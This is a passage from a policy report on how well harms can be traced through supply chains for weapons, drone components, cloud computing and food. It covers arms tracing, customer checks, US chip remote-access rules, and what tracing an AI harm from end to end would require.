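Suppose investigators recover a rifle from a militia. The militia probably won't say where it got the rifle, and the smugglers who supplied it have even less reason to. So the investigators read the maker's mark and serial number on the rifle's frame and ask the manufacturer who bought it. The manufacturer sold it to an army in 2012. The army's records show that it gave the rifle to the border guard in 2016, and the border guard last counted it in a depot in 2019. The depot is the likely point of diversion, so the investigators can now ask who had keys to it.

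The mark lets investigators skip the part of the chain that nobody will talk about. They go straight from the militia to the manufacturer, then follow the rifle forward until someone cannot account for it. The tenant in the housing example had no such mark, because her letter didn't name the model behind her score. Small Arms Survey (2009), a research group in Geneva, points out that even with a mark, investigators often fail to find the point of diversion.

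Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, runs many such traces with EU money. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision in support of a global reporting mechanism* (2026) describes its procedure. The organisation sends a trace request to a government or, if the item is not subject to export controls, to the company that made or exported it. It then waits 28 days before publishing anything about the item. When it receives a reply, it drafts a summary and gives the respondent another 28 days to correct it. If the reply names the next holder, the organisation sends that holder a new request. Replies are voluntary, so any holder could end the trace by not replying. If four holders each took 28 days to reply, the trace would last 16 weeks.

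### Marks, records and replies

Governments agreed on the basic rules for tracing guns in the United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* (2005), usually called the International Tracing Instrument. Under these rules, every new small arm should carry its maker's name, the country of manufacture and a serial number, or an equivalent code. The mark should be on a part the gun cannot work without, such as the frame. Importing countries should add their own mark where possible, so that investigators can start from the most recent importer instead of the factory.

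States should keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and all other records, including import and export records, for at least 20. If a company closes, its records should go to the state. A state that receives a trace request should supply all the relevant information it has. It may refuse a request in order to protect a criminal investigation, confidential information or national security, but it has to give its reason.

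*Connecting the Dots* (Small Arms Survey, 2006) explains that the Tracing Instrument is a political rather than a legal commitment and does not cover ammunition. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (United Nations, 2013) is legally binding, but only on countries that join it, and the United States and Russia have not. Article 11 requires exporting countries to assess the risk of diversion before a sale. A country that detects a diversion must take "appropriate measures", which may include warning other countries and investigating. Article 12 requires countries to keep records of their arms exports for at least ten years, half as long as the Tracing Instrument calls for. Neither article covers ammunition or parts sold separately.

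Weapons often outlast these records. Conflict Armament Research's *A Case For Tracing* reports that of 2,578 recovered weapons with a known date of manufacture, 71% were older than the 20-year limit and 64% were older than the 30-year limit. In 30% of the traces the organisation attempted, the records had been discarded or had reportedly expired, or the state or company that held them no longer existed.

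It sent 3,087 trace requests between 2015 and 2019 and received 1,238 replies, a rate of 40%. Reply rates varied widely by country, and seven European countries answered more than 95% of the time. If each holder independently had a 40% chance of replying, a trace that needed three replies would succeed only 6% of the time. At 95%, it would succeed 86% of the time. A trace's success therefore depends heavily on which countries the weapon has passed through.

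### Promises about end use

Before approving a sale, an exporting government usually asks for an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the weapons and often for what purpose. Many certificates include a promise not to re-export the weapons without that government's consent. Some governments also send inspectors after delivery.

| Measure | What it can prove | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
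| End-user certificate | Someone named a user and signed for the weapons | The signature is forged, or the named user is a front for another |
| Promise not to re-export | The recipient agreed to ask first | The recipient breaks the promise, and the exporter finds out only if a weapon turns up elsewhere |
| Check after delivery | The recipient had the weapons on the day of the inspection | Inspectors can't get in, or the weapons move after they leave |

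Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) documents 1,832 weapons and 40,984 pieces of ammunition recovered from Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014. Investigators recorded them during 111 days of inspections over more than three years. EU countries in Eastern Europe had sold some of them to the United States and Saudi Arabia. The buyers then broke their promises to the sellers by passing them on without permission, apparently to Syrian opposition forces.

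In the fastest case, an advanced anti-tank weapon went from an EU factory to the United States, then to a party in the Syrian war, and then to Islamic State in Iraq, all within two months. The manufacturer had broken no law, and a check of its paperwork would have found nothing wrong, just as a financial audit of the identity card project would have found every invoice in order.

The investigators traced only some of the items they documented, mostly those particularly important to their work. Their traces therefore prove that unauthorised re-export supplied Islamic State, but do not show what share of its arsenal came that way. The group also captured many weapons from Iraqi and Syrian government forces.

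They could not have traced everything anyway. Small-calibre rounds made up almost 93% of the ammunition, and loose rounds rarely carry the lot numbers needed to find them in a factory's records. People along the chain had also painted over or ground off marks, and had taken ammunition out of boxes that would have identified the shipment.

Serial numbers were useful even when nobody replied. Almost half the weapons had numbers close to those of identical weapons in the sample, so the investigators could sort them into 240 sets that had probably left the factory together or in successive batches. One hoard near Mosul contained 122 Chinese light machine guns with numbers in or near sequence. This suggests that one intended recipient had lost a large consignment, which investigators could not have inferred from a single gun.

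### Checks after delivery

The US State Department checks foreign buyers of American weapons through a programme called Blue Lantern, both before and after shipment. The department closed more than 350 cases in the 2025 fiscal year, and 27% were unfavourable, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* puts the previous year's share at more than a third.

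An unfavourable result does not mean that anyone diverted a weapon. The most common reason, in 55 cases, was that someone refused to cooperate. In 20 cases officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that the foreign party existed. The 27% figure also isn't an estimate for all arms exports, because the department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag applications for possible checks. Regional figures are even less reliable. The unfavourable rate in South and Central Asia rose from 16.7% to 50%, but the region accounted for only 4% of new checks, or about 16 checks.

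The Pentagon counts some especially sensitive weapons individually by serial number, and in Ukraine it was supposed to do this within 90 days of their arrival. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that on 2 June 2023 counts were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in such weapons, or 59%. A weapon with an overdue count isn't necessarily missing, and the inspector general did not examine whether any had been diverted, as the military news site Task & Purpose noted.

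DoD OIG's *Follow-Up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that compliance had risen from 40% to 88% by May 2024, although the number of these weapons in Ukraine had grown by 81%. It attributed the improvement to recording serial numbers before shipment, standard procedures at the logistics hubs, and quarterly reports by Ukraine's own forces. Those reports can cover weapons at the front that American inspectors cannot safely reach, but they make the count depend on the party being inspected.

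The remaining gap involved weapons that an ally had received from the United States and later sent to Ukraine. This added a link to the chain, and the American office in Kyiv did not always know about the transfers because no rule required the State Department to tell it about them. Another audit found gaps in the tracking of American weapons in Israel, which investigators blamed on staff shortages and changed conditions, according to Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025).

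### Electronic parts in drones and missiles

Governments have controlled exports of rifles and missiles for decades, but long treated most of the electronics inside missiles as ordinary goods. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), written with Conflict Armament Research, describes investigators' attempts to trace such parts. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the organisation documented well over 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons. By April 2025 it had sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests to trace them.

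The parts carried the marks of about 300 companies. The investigators found no evidence that any of these companies had exported missile or drone parts directly to Iran or North Korea, or to Russia since the invasion. They also found no evidence that any of the companies had known about the military use before the sale. Diversion typically happened later, often at a distributor, and many traces led to the same few large distributors.

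Distributors make parts harder to trace because they split up batches of identical parts. Say a factory sells 30,000 relays from one production run to three distributors, each of which resells them to 200 customers. A relay recovered from a missile carries the maker's name and perhaps a date, but no serial number. The factory can name the three distributors and they can name their customers, but that leaves 600 possible buyers, some of whom may have resold their relays online. An EU manufacturer whose relay turned up in a North Korean missile in December 2024 described similar difficulties.

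Investigators can narrow the list of suspects by comparing traces. They found two components from one European company in the navigation systems of three North Korean missiles that Russia fired at Ukraine in 2024. The company had legally exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong, and the trace then led to three wholesalers in China. One was reported as a customer both for parts found in March and for parts found in September. Another had taken part in trade shows between China and North Korea since at least 2009. These are good reasons to suspect both, but the documents didn't show who had sent the parts to North Korea.

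Manufacturers may also learn of a diversion too late to prevent further sales. A Chinese company made one voltage converter in the second week of January 2023, and investigators removed it from a crashed Iranian drone in Ukraine on 22 April. Even a manufacturer that stopped supplying a buyer as soon as it heard about a part in a drone could already have sold that buyer several more months' worth of parts.

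### What tracing has led to

Traces have led to some official action. Belgian police used data from the Islamic State study to investigate supplies of bomb components. After unfavourable Blue Lantern checks, the State Department has refused licences, removed companies from pending ones and referred cases for enforcement. The EU Council credits Conflict Armament Research's database with supporting prosecutions and sanctions, but it does so in a proposal to keep funding the work and gives no figure for convictions.

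Examining the wreckage also showed which ordinary parts governments should control. In February 2024 the G7 and the EU updated a list of 50 customs categories of goods at particular risk of being diverted to Russia's arms industry. The list covered more than 90% of the parts that investigators compared it with, which came from three types of drone and missile.

Some companies responded too. In January 2026 Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, met the Dutch chip maker NXP, which reviewed its procedures. By April, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026), he was "cautiously optimistic" that Russia had stopped receiving parts from the Netherlands. But the same drones contained American and Swiss-branded parts from late 2025 and a growing share of Chinese ones. Also in April, Ukraine's military intelligence service listed 137 German components in Russian weapons, according to Euronews'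 *German-made components found in Russian drones despite EU sanctions* (2026). Ukraine has since given its partners hundreds more leads (President of Ukraine, *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers*, 2026).

Buyers who lose one supplier often find another. KB Navis, which makes navigation units for Russian missiles, stopped importing from Europe right after the invasion and bought much more from a company in China. The US sanctioned JSC Morion, a Russian supplier of oscillators, in October 2024, and the EU did so in February 2025, but according to Hayes, Morion still imported parts through a Chinese company.

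The effect on weapons production seems to vary. In one Russian cruise missile, 29% of the parts made in 2021 were Russian, compared with 90% of those made in 2023. Foreign parts may have become harder to get, though this was a single missile, and Russia may have been using up foreign parts it had bought earlier. By contrast, in 20 drones based on the Iranian Shahed 136, investigators could identify the brand of more than 1,400 parts, and all but 15 of these were foreign.

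Officials sometimes learn of a violation and do little about it. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) found that the State Department had reported three violations of end-use terms to Congress since 2019, but could not show that it had decided whether most of the other incidents it knew about had to be reported. The department had also not shared its findings with the American officials who work with foreign militaries on arms transfers, although they could have acted to prevent similar incidents.

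A manufacturer has more options if it can still control its product after the sale. Islamic State modified commercial drones to drop explosives on Iraqi troops. When Conflict Armament Research traced the drones, it learned that their manufacturer had already blocked them electronically from flying in Iraq and Syria. An AI provider has the same kind of control because it can suspend accounts, whereas the maker of a relay cannot control the part once it leaves the factory.

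### Chips, accounts and model files

A weapons trace works best when a single physical item carries a unique mark, the old records still exist, and each holder responds to trace requests. The chips that run AI models meet these conditions better than accounts or copied files do.

| Condition | AI chip | Account with an AI provider | Copied model file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique mark | Usually, in the form of a serial number | Yes, within the provider's own system | No, because identical copies have the same hash |
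| Single physical item | Yes | No, because many people can share it | No, because copying leaves the original in place |
| Records that still exist | Often for the first sale, less reliably for resales | Only while the provider and any reseller keep their logs | Perhaps for a download, seldom for later copies |
| A holder who answers | The manufacturer probably will, a smuggler won't | The provider may, but a relay has reason not to | The hosting site may, but an anonymous uploader may not |

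A model file's hash works like the lot number on a box of ammunition. It can identify an unaltered model, but not which copy someone used. A developer could mark each recipient's copy differently to learn whose copy had leaked, but the mark would be the same for everyone who received the leaked copy.

If a soldier sells a missile, the next inventory will be one short. But an inspector would find nothing missing if an employee copied a model's weights and sold them, because the company would still have its own copy.

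Someone investigating an AI harm is unlikely to need a 30-year-old export licence, but a provider that deletes prompts after 30 days could lose the evidence before the tenant has received her letter. An AI reseller that shuts down generally has no duty to hand its logs to the state, whereas gun companies that close are expected to hand over their records under the Tracing Instrument.

A large AI chip is much easier to trace than a relay, because it is expensive and has its own serial number. But investigators find a missile's parts in the wreckage, whereas a harmful answer from a model leaves them no chip to examine. Knowing where a chip is also isn't enough to establish who is using it. Its owner can rent it over the internet to a customer in another country, and an inspector who visits the data centre will still find it in the right rack with the right serial number.

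## Customer checks for cloud computing

An investigator trying to find out who is using a rented chip has to start with the company that rents it out, which may know little about its customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) summarises the American cloud industry's responses to a 2021 Commerce Department request for comments. According to those responses, companies collected no uniform set of information before opening an account, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method.

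Banks have faced the same problem for much longer. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a seller to establish who its customer is, and sometimes who owns or controls that customer.

### What banks have to find out

When an American bank opens an account for a person, it must get their name, date of birth, address and an identification number, and take reasonable steps to check them. It keeps these details for five years after the account closes. If the customer is a company, the bank must generally also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. These include anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company, plus one person who runs it.

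The ownership test is easy to avoid. If five cousins each own 20% of a company, none reaches the 25% threshold, and the bank may learn only the name of a director paid to stand in for them.

Banks also move money for people who aren't their customers. A small bank in Riga can open an account with a bank in New York and use it to make dollar payments for its own customers. The New York bank is in much the same position as an AI company that sells through a reseller. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects the New York bank to examine the Riga bank's checks rather than check all of the Riga bank's customers itself. If those customers can use the account directly, the New York bank must also be satisfied that the Riga bank has checked them and can supply their details on request.

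Relying on an intermediary to check its customers works only if the intermediary is honest. In December 2022 Danske Bank, Denmark's largest, pleaded guilty in the United States to deceiving American banks about the customers and controls of its Estonian branch. The branch had moved about $160 billion through those banks for customers who lived outside Estonia, many of them in Russia.

An American bank that transfers $3,000 or more must also send the payer's name, address and account number to the next bank, which must pass them on. If Anna pays Ben $5,000 through a chain of three banks, the third bank receives Anna's name even though only the first has dealt with her. Police who start with Ben's bank can learn who paid him without questioning the other two.

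Requests to AI models don't identify the user as reliably, because the user codes that OpenAI and Anthropic accept are optional and an aggregator can drop them. The banking rule is also limited, because a bank that knows Anna's name still doesn't know what the $5,000 was for.

### The American proposal of 2024

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs most American export controls, proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for companies that rent out computing power and storage. The original concern was hackers who rented American servers for an attack, abandoned them and quickly rented others. Some bought access through foreign resellers that might not record their customers' identities, so a court order to the American company could fail to identify them.

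Under the proposal, providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and the IP addresses customers connected from, and kept these records for two years after an account closed or fell out of use.

Section 7.303 would have required a provider to make sure that each of its foreign resellers ran its own written identification programme, and to give the department a copy on request. If a reseller did not run one, or made no good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, the provider would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

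The New York bank has a similar duty towards the Riga bank, and the proposal had a similar limit. It defined a foreign reseller as a foreign person who opens an account with an American provider to pass the provider's services on to a third party. Someone who bought capacity from that reseller and resold it would have had no account with the American provider, so they would have counted only as the first reseller's customer. The first reseller would have had to check who they were, but perhaps not who bought from them.

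Under Section 7.308, which covered AI training, a provider would have had 15 days to report a transaction it knew could let a foreign customer train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would have reported such customers to the provider, which would have forwarded the reports. The department would have decided which models counted. The executive order behind this part of the proposal had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, about 33 times the number needed to train the base model in the earlier fine-tuning calculation.

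A company that broke the rules could have faced a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The maximum criminal penalties for wilful violations were a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

The comment period ended in April 2024, and the Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order that called for training reports and checks by foreign resellers. He left in place an order from the end of his first term that called for checks on providers' direct customers. As of December 2026, those checks still appear to be only a proposal. The bureau's latest rule on computing amends ten parts of the federal trade regulations, but not the part where the identity checks would have gone.

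### The rule of November 2026

The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November. It regulates the supply of chips to data centres, so it can apply to non-American cloud companies.

The bureau held in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in a third country could therefore rent chips over the internet to a Chinese company that could not legally buy them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies.

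The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had already set some rules about remote users in January, when it agreed to consider applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The recipient must have know-your-customer (KYC) procedures that keep out unauthorised remote users. The applicant must also list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.

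The November rule applies to data centres everywhere. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to give certain companies significant computing power, directly or indirectly. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

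Under American export regulations, as in the courts, someone who deliberately avoids confirming a highly probable fact can count as knowing it. An exporter who sees a warning sign and decides not to ask therefore takes a risk. The rule also makes it harder to plead ignorance by directing data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers.

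### How much computing power counts

Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). To get a chip's TPP, one multiplies its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758. The number of chips it takes to exceed the threshold depends on the model:

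| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |

At 40% of their top speed, 758 H100s would take about 116 days to do 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the amount used to train the base model in the fine-tuning calculation. They would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in the 2023 order, so the new rule covers much smaller customers than the old proposal's training reports would have.

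The threshold is based on the size of the cluster, regardless of how long a customer uses it. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s for a year without triggering the licence requirement, and could train three models of that size in that time.

Many harmful uses need far less. The housing tool's model, with 7 billion weights, would fit easily on a single H100. A high threshold makes sense for the rule's purpose, which is to slow the development of advanced AI that could serve foreign armies and intelligence agencies, but it does little to help someone trace a harm like the tenant's.

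Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies across "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule simply by spreading chips over several buildings.

The rule also covers changes of use. Suppose a data centre buys 2,000 H100s for European customers, and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The original exporter did nothing wrong if it had no reason to expect this. But whoever makes the transfer, such as the data centre's owner or operator, now needs a licence, even if they took no part in the original sale.

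Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, are exempt. This exemption is harder to check than anything else in the rule because it depends on what the customer does with the chips. A retailer could rent 1,000 H100s for its recommendations and use them at night to train a language model. The retailer's name, address and owners would be the same either way, so the data centre would have to monitor the work or take the retailer's word for it.

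A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The bureau is accepting comments on the whole rule until 19 January 2027 and may change it afterwards.

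### When a customer sublets

Suppose a data centre in Norway leases 1,000 H100s to a cloud firm in Dublin. The Dublin firm sublets 800 of them to a broker in Dubai, who rents them to a company in Shenzhen. The 800 chips have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, which is above the threshold. The rule counts indirect access, so it still applies despite the two middlemen.

| Party | What it can easily see | Its position under the rule |
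|---|---|---|
| Chip exporter | An order from Norway | Needed a licence only if it had knowledge of the Shenzhen customer when it shipped the chips |
| Norwegian data centre | The Dublin firm's papers and payments | Must check its customer, and may need a licence once its chips serve Shenzhen |
| Dublin firm | The broker's papers and payments | May need a licence if subletting counts as a transfer of the chips |
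| Dubai broker | The Shenzhen company | The same, but American officials may find it hard to reach |

The Dublin firm could pass every ownership check because it is Irish. The data centre would learn about Shenzhen only if it asked the Dublin firm about its customers and the Dublin firm asked the broker the same question. The rule's introduction assigns due diligence to data centres, exporters and chip factories, but not clearly to firms that only lease and sublet capacity. Those firms could still be liable if they knowingly took part in a violation.

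A cautious data centre would therefore put a flow-down clause in its lease. The clause could ban subletting without consent and require each tenant to identify its own customers, and their owners, before giving them access. Tenants can break such promises, but the data centre has an advantage over an arms exporter, because the chips stay in its building and it can switch them off.

Subletting can also make a customer look smaller. If the Dublin firm sublet 400 chips through each of two brokers, neither broker would exceed the threshold, but the company in Shenzhen would still have all 800. Only someone who could see both subleases would know that the brokers had the same customer.

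### When the provider knows the customer

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. No know-your-customer (KYC) check would have found a problem, because the customer was part of Israel's defence ministry and had not hidden this from Microsoft. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had met the unit's commander in 2021. Microsoft said it had not known what kind of data the unit would store.

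Earlier that year, Microsoft had reviewed the Israeli military's use of its technology and found no evidence that the military had used it to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the August reports, it ordered a second review, which found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit within the ministry.

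The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails, and didn't read the ministry's files because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. So the company already held some of the relevant evidence when it completed its first review, but it didn't know what to look for until journalists with leaked documents and inside sources showed it. A cloud provider can tell from billing records that a customer is storing an unusual amount of data, but not that the data consists of other people's phone calls.

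Cutting off the services may also not have ended the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources expected them to go to Amazon's cloud.

Identity checks are more useful when the problem is who the customer is, as with a company under sanctions. They can also help after a harm, because an investigator who knows which account was involved can find out whom to question. To prevent the harm in the Microsoft case, a provider would have had to ask about purpose, for example by requiring a military customer to explain a request for an unusually large amount of audio storage. The customer could lie, but the provider would have a record of the answer.

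### Objections to identity checks

Some respondents told the Commerce Department that identity rules would be ineffective because capable hackers know how to avoid them. Research on company formation gives this claim some support. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for companies that nobody could trace to them. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identity documents and 22% asked for none. The study is old and did not test cloud companies, but a data centre operator trying to find out who owns a foreign customer may have to rely on documents from firms like these.

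Imperfect checks can still make evasion slower and more expensive. A hacker who needs a new server every few days has to pass the check each time, while a state-backed company that wants one large cluster for a year has to deceive the provider only once. The checks in the 2024 proposal would therefore probably have hindered the hackers who first prompted it more than a determined AI developer.

A customer can also split its work between providers. Someone who rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres has 7,000 chips, and no site exceeds the threshold. This works well for running a finished model, because each request can go to any site. Training is harder to split, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and the rule counts sites together if they are networked to work as one. Under the 2024 proposal, a customer could also have moved a half-trained model to a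 new provider every month, so that no provider saw enough of the training run to recognise it.

Splitting can also be a way to comply with the rule. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to keep the capacity they sell to companies from the listed countries separate from their other capacity. Those companies might then have smaller clusters, as the bureau presumably wants, or several small clusters that together are just as useful for running models.

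If every cloud provider sent a regulator a list of its customers, with their owners and payment details, the regulator could match names across providers and catch more customers who split their computing to stay below the threshold. But the lists would have to include customers below the threshold, so a rule meant for a few hundred large companies would also require information about a great many small ones.

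Collecting so much information also creates risks. Stored identity documents attract thieves, and the provider's contractors may hold copies. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers who attacked one of its contractors might have obtained photographs of identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. A journalist or dissident who rents a server anonymously may also have good reason to fear a customer list that governments can demand.

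The Commerce Department replied in 2024 that European and Californian privacy law either didn't protect the information the department wanted or made exceptions for collecting it. This addresses the question of legality better than it addresses the worry about theft. A stronger reply is that an identity check doesn't require anybody to read a customer's files. But a provider that checks only identity may know no more about the end use than Microsoft did, so providers that do more to protect privacy can generally do less about misuse.

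Most commenters on the department's 2021 plans expected substantial costs and wanted the department to weigh them against the benefits. The cost of checks can be a much smaller share of a large customer's bill than of a small customer's. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 758 of them cost about $13 million a year, so spending $10,000 to investigate the customer's owners would add less than 0.1%. But a $20 document check would double the first month's bill for a student who rents a $20 server. This favours basing checks on how much computing power a customer rents, though such checks would miss a hacker who needs only a small server.

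Banks' experience suggests that some intermediaries may lose business because of customer checks. The number of active relationships between banks that hold accounts for one another fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, and banks often cited the expense of compliance and the fear of penalties as reasons. Low interest rates and mergers probably also played a part. Cloud companies that had to vouch for every reseller's checks might similarly drop small resellers in poor countries, including honest ones, because their business wouldn't justify the expense and risk.

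Respondents also warned that customers would move to foreign providers if the government restricted access to American ones. The 2024 proposal was open to this objection because it covered only American providers and their resellers. The November rule is less open to it because it applies to the chips wherever they are, so a Norwegian or Malaysian data centre that wants more of them has to comply. The bureau has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

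Customers can still switch to data centres that use Chinese chips, if those chips are good enough for the job. American officials would then have no licence to refuse or supplier to question. The rule is too new for anyone to know how many customers will switch. Singapore's government was still consulting companies about the rule's effect on them when EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) appeared, and data centres with existing Chinese customers have until February to decide whether to apply for a licence or drop them.

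## What it would take to trace an AI harm end to end

Suppose the tenant in the housing example hires a lawyer to trace the harm from the agency's letter back to the developer's test results. Each obstacle the lawyer meets points to something a traceable chain must have.

The letter doesn't mention a tool or a model, so she needs identifiers for the parties and for whatever they passed on, and these must still work after a company changes its name or the software version changes. Investigators can trace a militia's rifle directly to its manufacturer only because the rifle has a serial number. The nearest equivalent is a code for the individual request if the model is hosted, or for the exact version the firm ran if it was downloaded.

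An identifier is useless unless somebody recorded where the item went. Each party has to record what it received and from whom, what it passed on and to whom, and which incoming item became which outgoing one. In aid projects, one missing grant identifier is enough to break the trail. The records also have to last until somebody asks for them, and records of old weapons often don't.

The lawyer also needs a right to question the parties and a deadline for their answers. Weapons investigators rely on voluntary replies and often get none. She must be able to question firms her client never dealt with, so each contract needs a flow-down clause requiring the next party to keep records and answer too. Without one, she would be like a pension fund that has no contract with the venture funds beneath its fund of funds.

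Complete paperwork can still omit the end use, as the EU's records of patrol boats in Libya did, so someone has to check what the final user does. Failing to reply must also have consequences, because the operator of an unauthorised relay otherwise has every reason to stay silent. One model is the EU's revised product liability rules, under which a distributor that can't name its supplier within a month can become liable itself.

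None of the four chains has all of this. The table gives a rough judgement of usual practice in each:

| Requirement | Funds of funds | Aid through agencies | Resold model access | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identifiers | Partly met: companies have them, pooled money doesn't | Partly met: projects can have them, equipment lists are patchy | Partly met: accounts have them, user codes are optional | Partly met: any change to a file changes its hash |
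| Record at every hand-off | Met, though the records are private | Partly met: American public records stop at the first subaward | Partly met: relays hide theirs | Partly met: naming the parent model is optional |
| Long retention | Partly met: depends on the manager | Partly met: usually three years for American grants | Absent: no common minimum | Absent: uploaders can delete a model at any time |
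| Right to ask, deadline to answer | Partly met: covers one link | Partly met: donors can ask, ministries can refuse | Partly met: covers the direct customer | Absent |
| Flow-down clauses | Partly met: only if an investor negotiates them | Partly met: bind subrecipients, seldom the ministry | Partly met: unauthorised resellers ignore them | Partly met: later licences often omit them |
| Checks on actual use | Absent | Partly met: some donors send monitors | Partly met: whoever runs the model can check requests | Absent |
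| Consequence for silence | Partly met: investors can refuse the next fund | Partly met: donors can withhold later payments | Partly met: providers can close accounts | Absent: the copies keep working |

Partly meeting a requirement helps less in a long chain than in a short one, because small chances of failure at each link compound, as in the vⁿ calculation.

### Neighbours' records or a central register

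Food companies have long had to trace products through supply chains. Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), the EU's general food law, requires every food business to be able to identify its suppliers and the businesses it supplies, and to give the authorities this information on demand. Retailers don't have to record the shoppers they sell to, according to the European Commission's *Safety requirements*. Officials can trace a product without any one business knowing the whole chain. If a jam makes people ill, they can go from the supermarket to the jam maker and then to the fruit wholesaler.

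A severe outbreak of a dangerous strain of E. coli tested this system in 2011. Germany reported the outbreak on 21 May, and early evidence pointed to salad vegetables. After the first efforts to find the source failed, a task force formed in early June and began tracing food backwards and forwards along the chain (Food Safety News, 2011). All the clusters of illness with enough information led to sprouts from a single German producer, according to *Shiga toxin-producing E. coli (STEC) O104:H4 2011 outbreaks in Europe*, a report by EFSA, the EU's food safety agency. On 5 July EFSA named one lot of Egyptian fenugreek seeds as the most likely link with a French outbreak (New Food, 2011).

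That was 45 days after Germany's report, but the figure is a poor measure of how fast companies produced their records, because investigators first had to work out which food was to blame. This was difficult because people fell ill well after eating it and sprouts don't keep for long. Someone investigating an AI harm may face a similar delay before learning that a model was involved. Once German officials had a suspect batch, they could also trace it forward. BfR, Germany's risk assessment institute, says the batch had gone to businesses in at least 14 other countries.

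American food companies also had to record where their products came from and where they went. In 2009 Daniel Levinson, the inspector general of the US health department, testified that his office had bought 40 products and could trace only five through every stage. Three of those five were eggs whose supply chain consisted of just a farm and a retailer (Jaquith, 2009, *Feds can't ID the source or destination of our food*).

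For 31 other products, investigators could identify only the facilities that had probably handled them. Produce Processing's *Federal agency finds recordkeeping lacking in food bought at retail* explains that these facilities had no specific lot codes or couldn't say exactly when goods had arrived or left. They knew whom they traded with, but not which delivery had ended up in which product. An aggregator would have the same problem if it knew it bought from three AI developers and sold to the software firm, but not whose model had answered a particular request.

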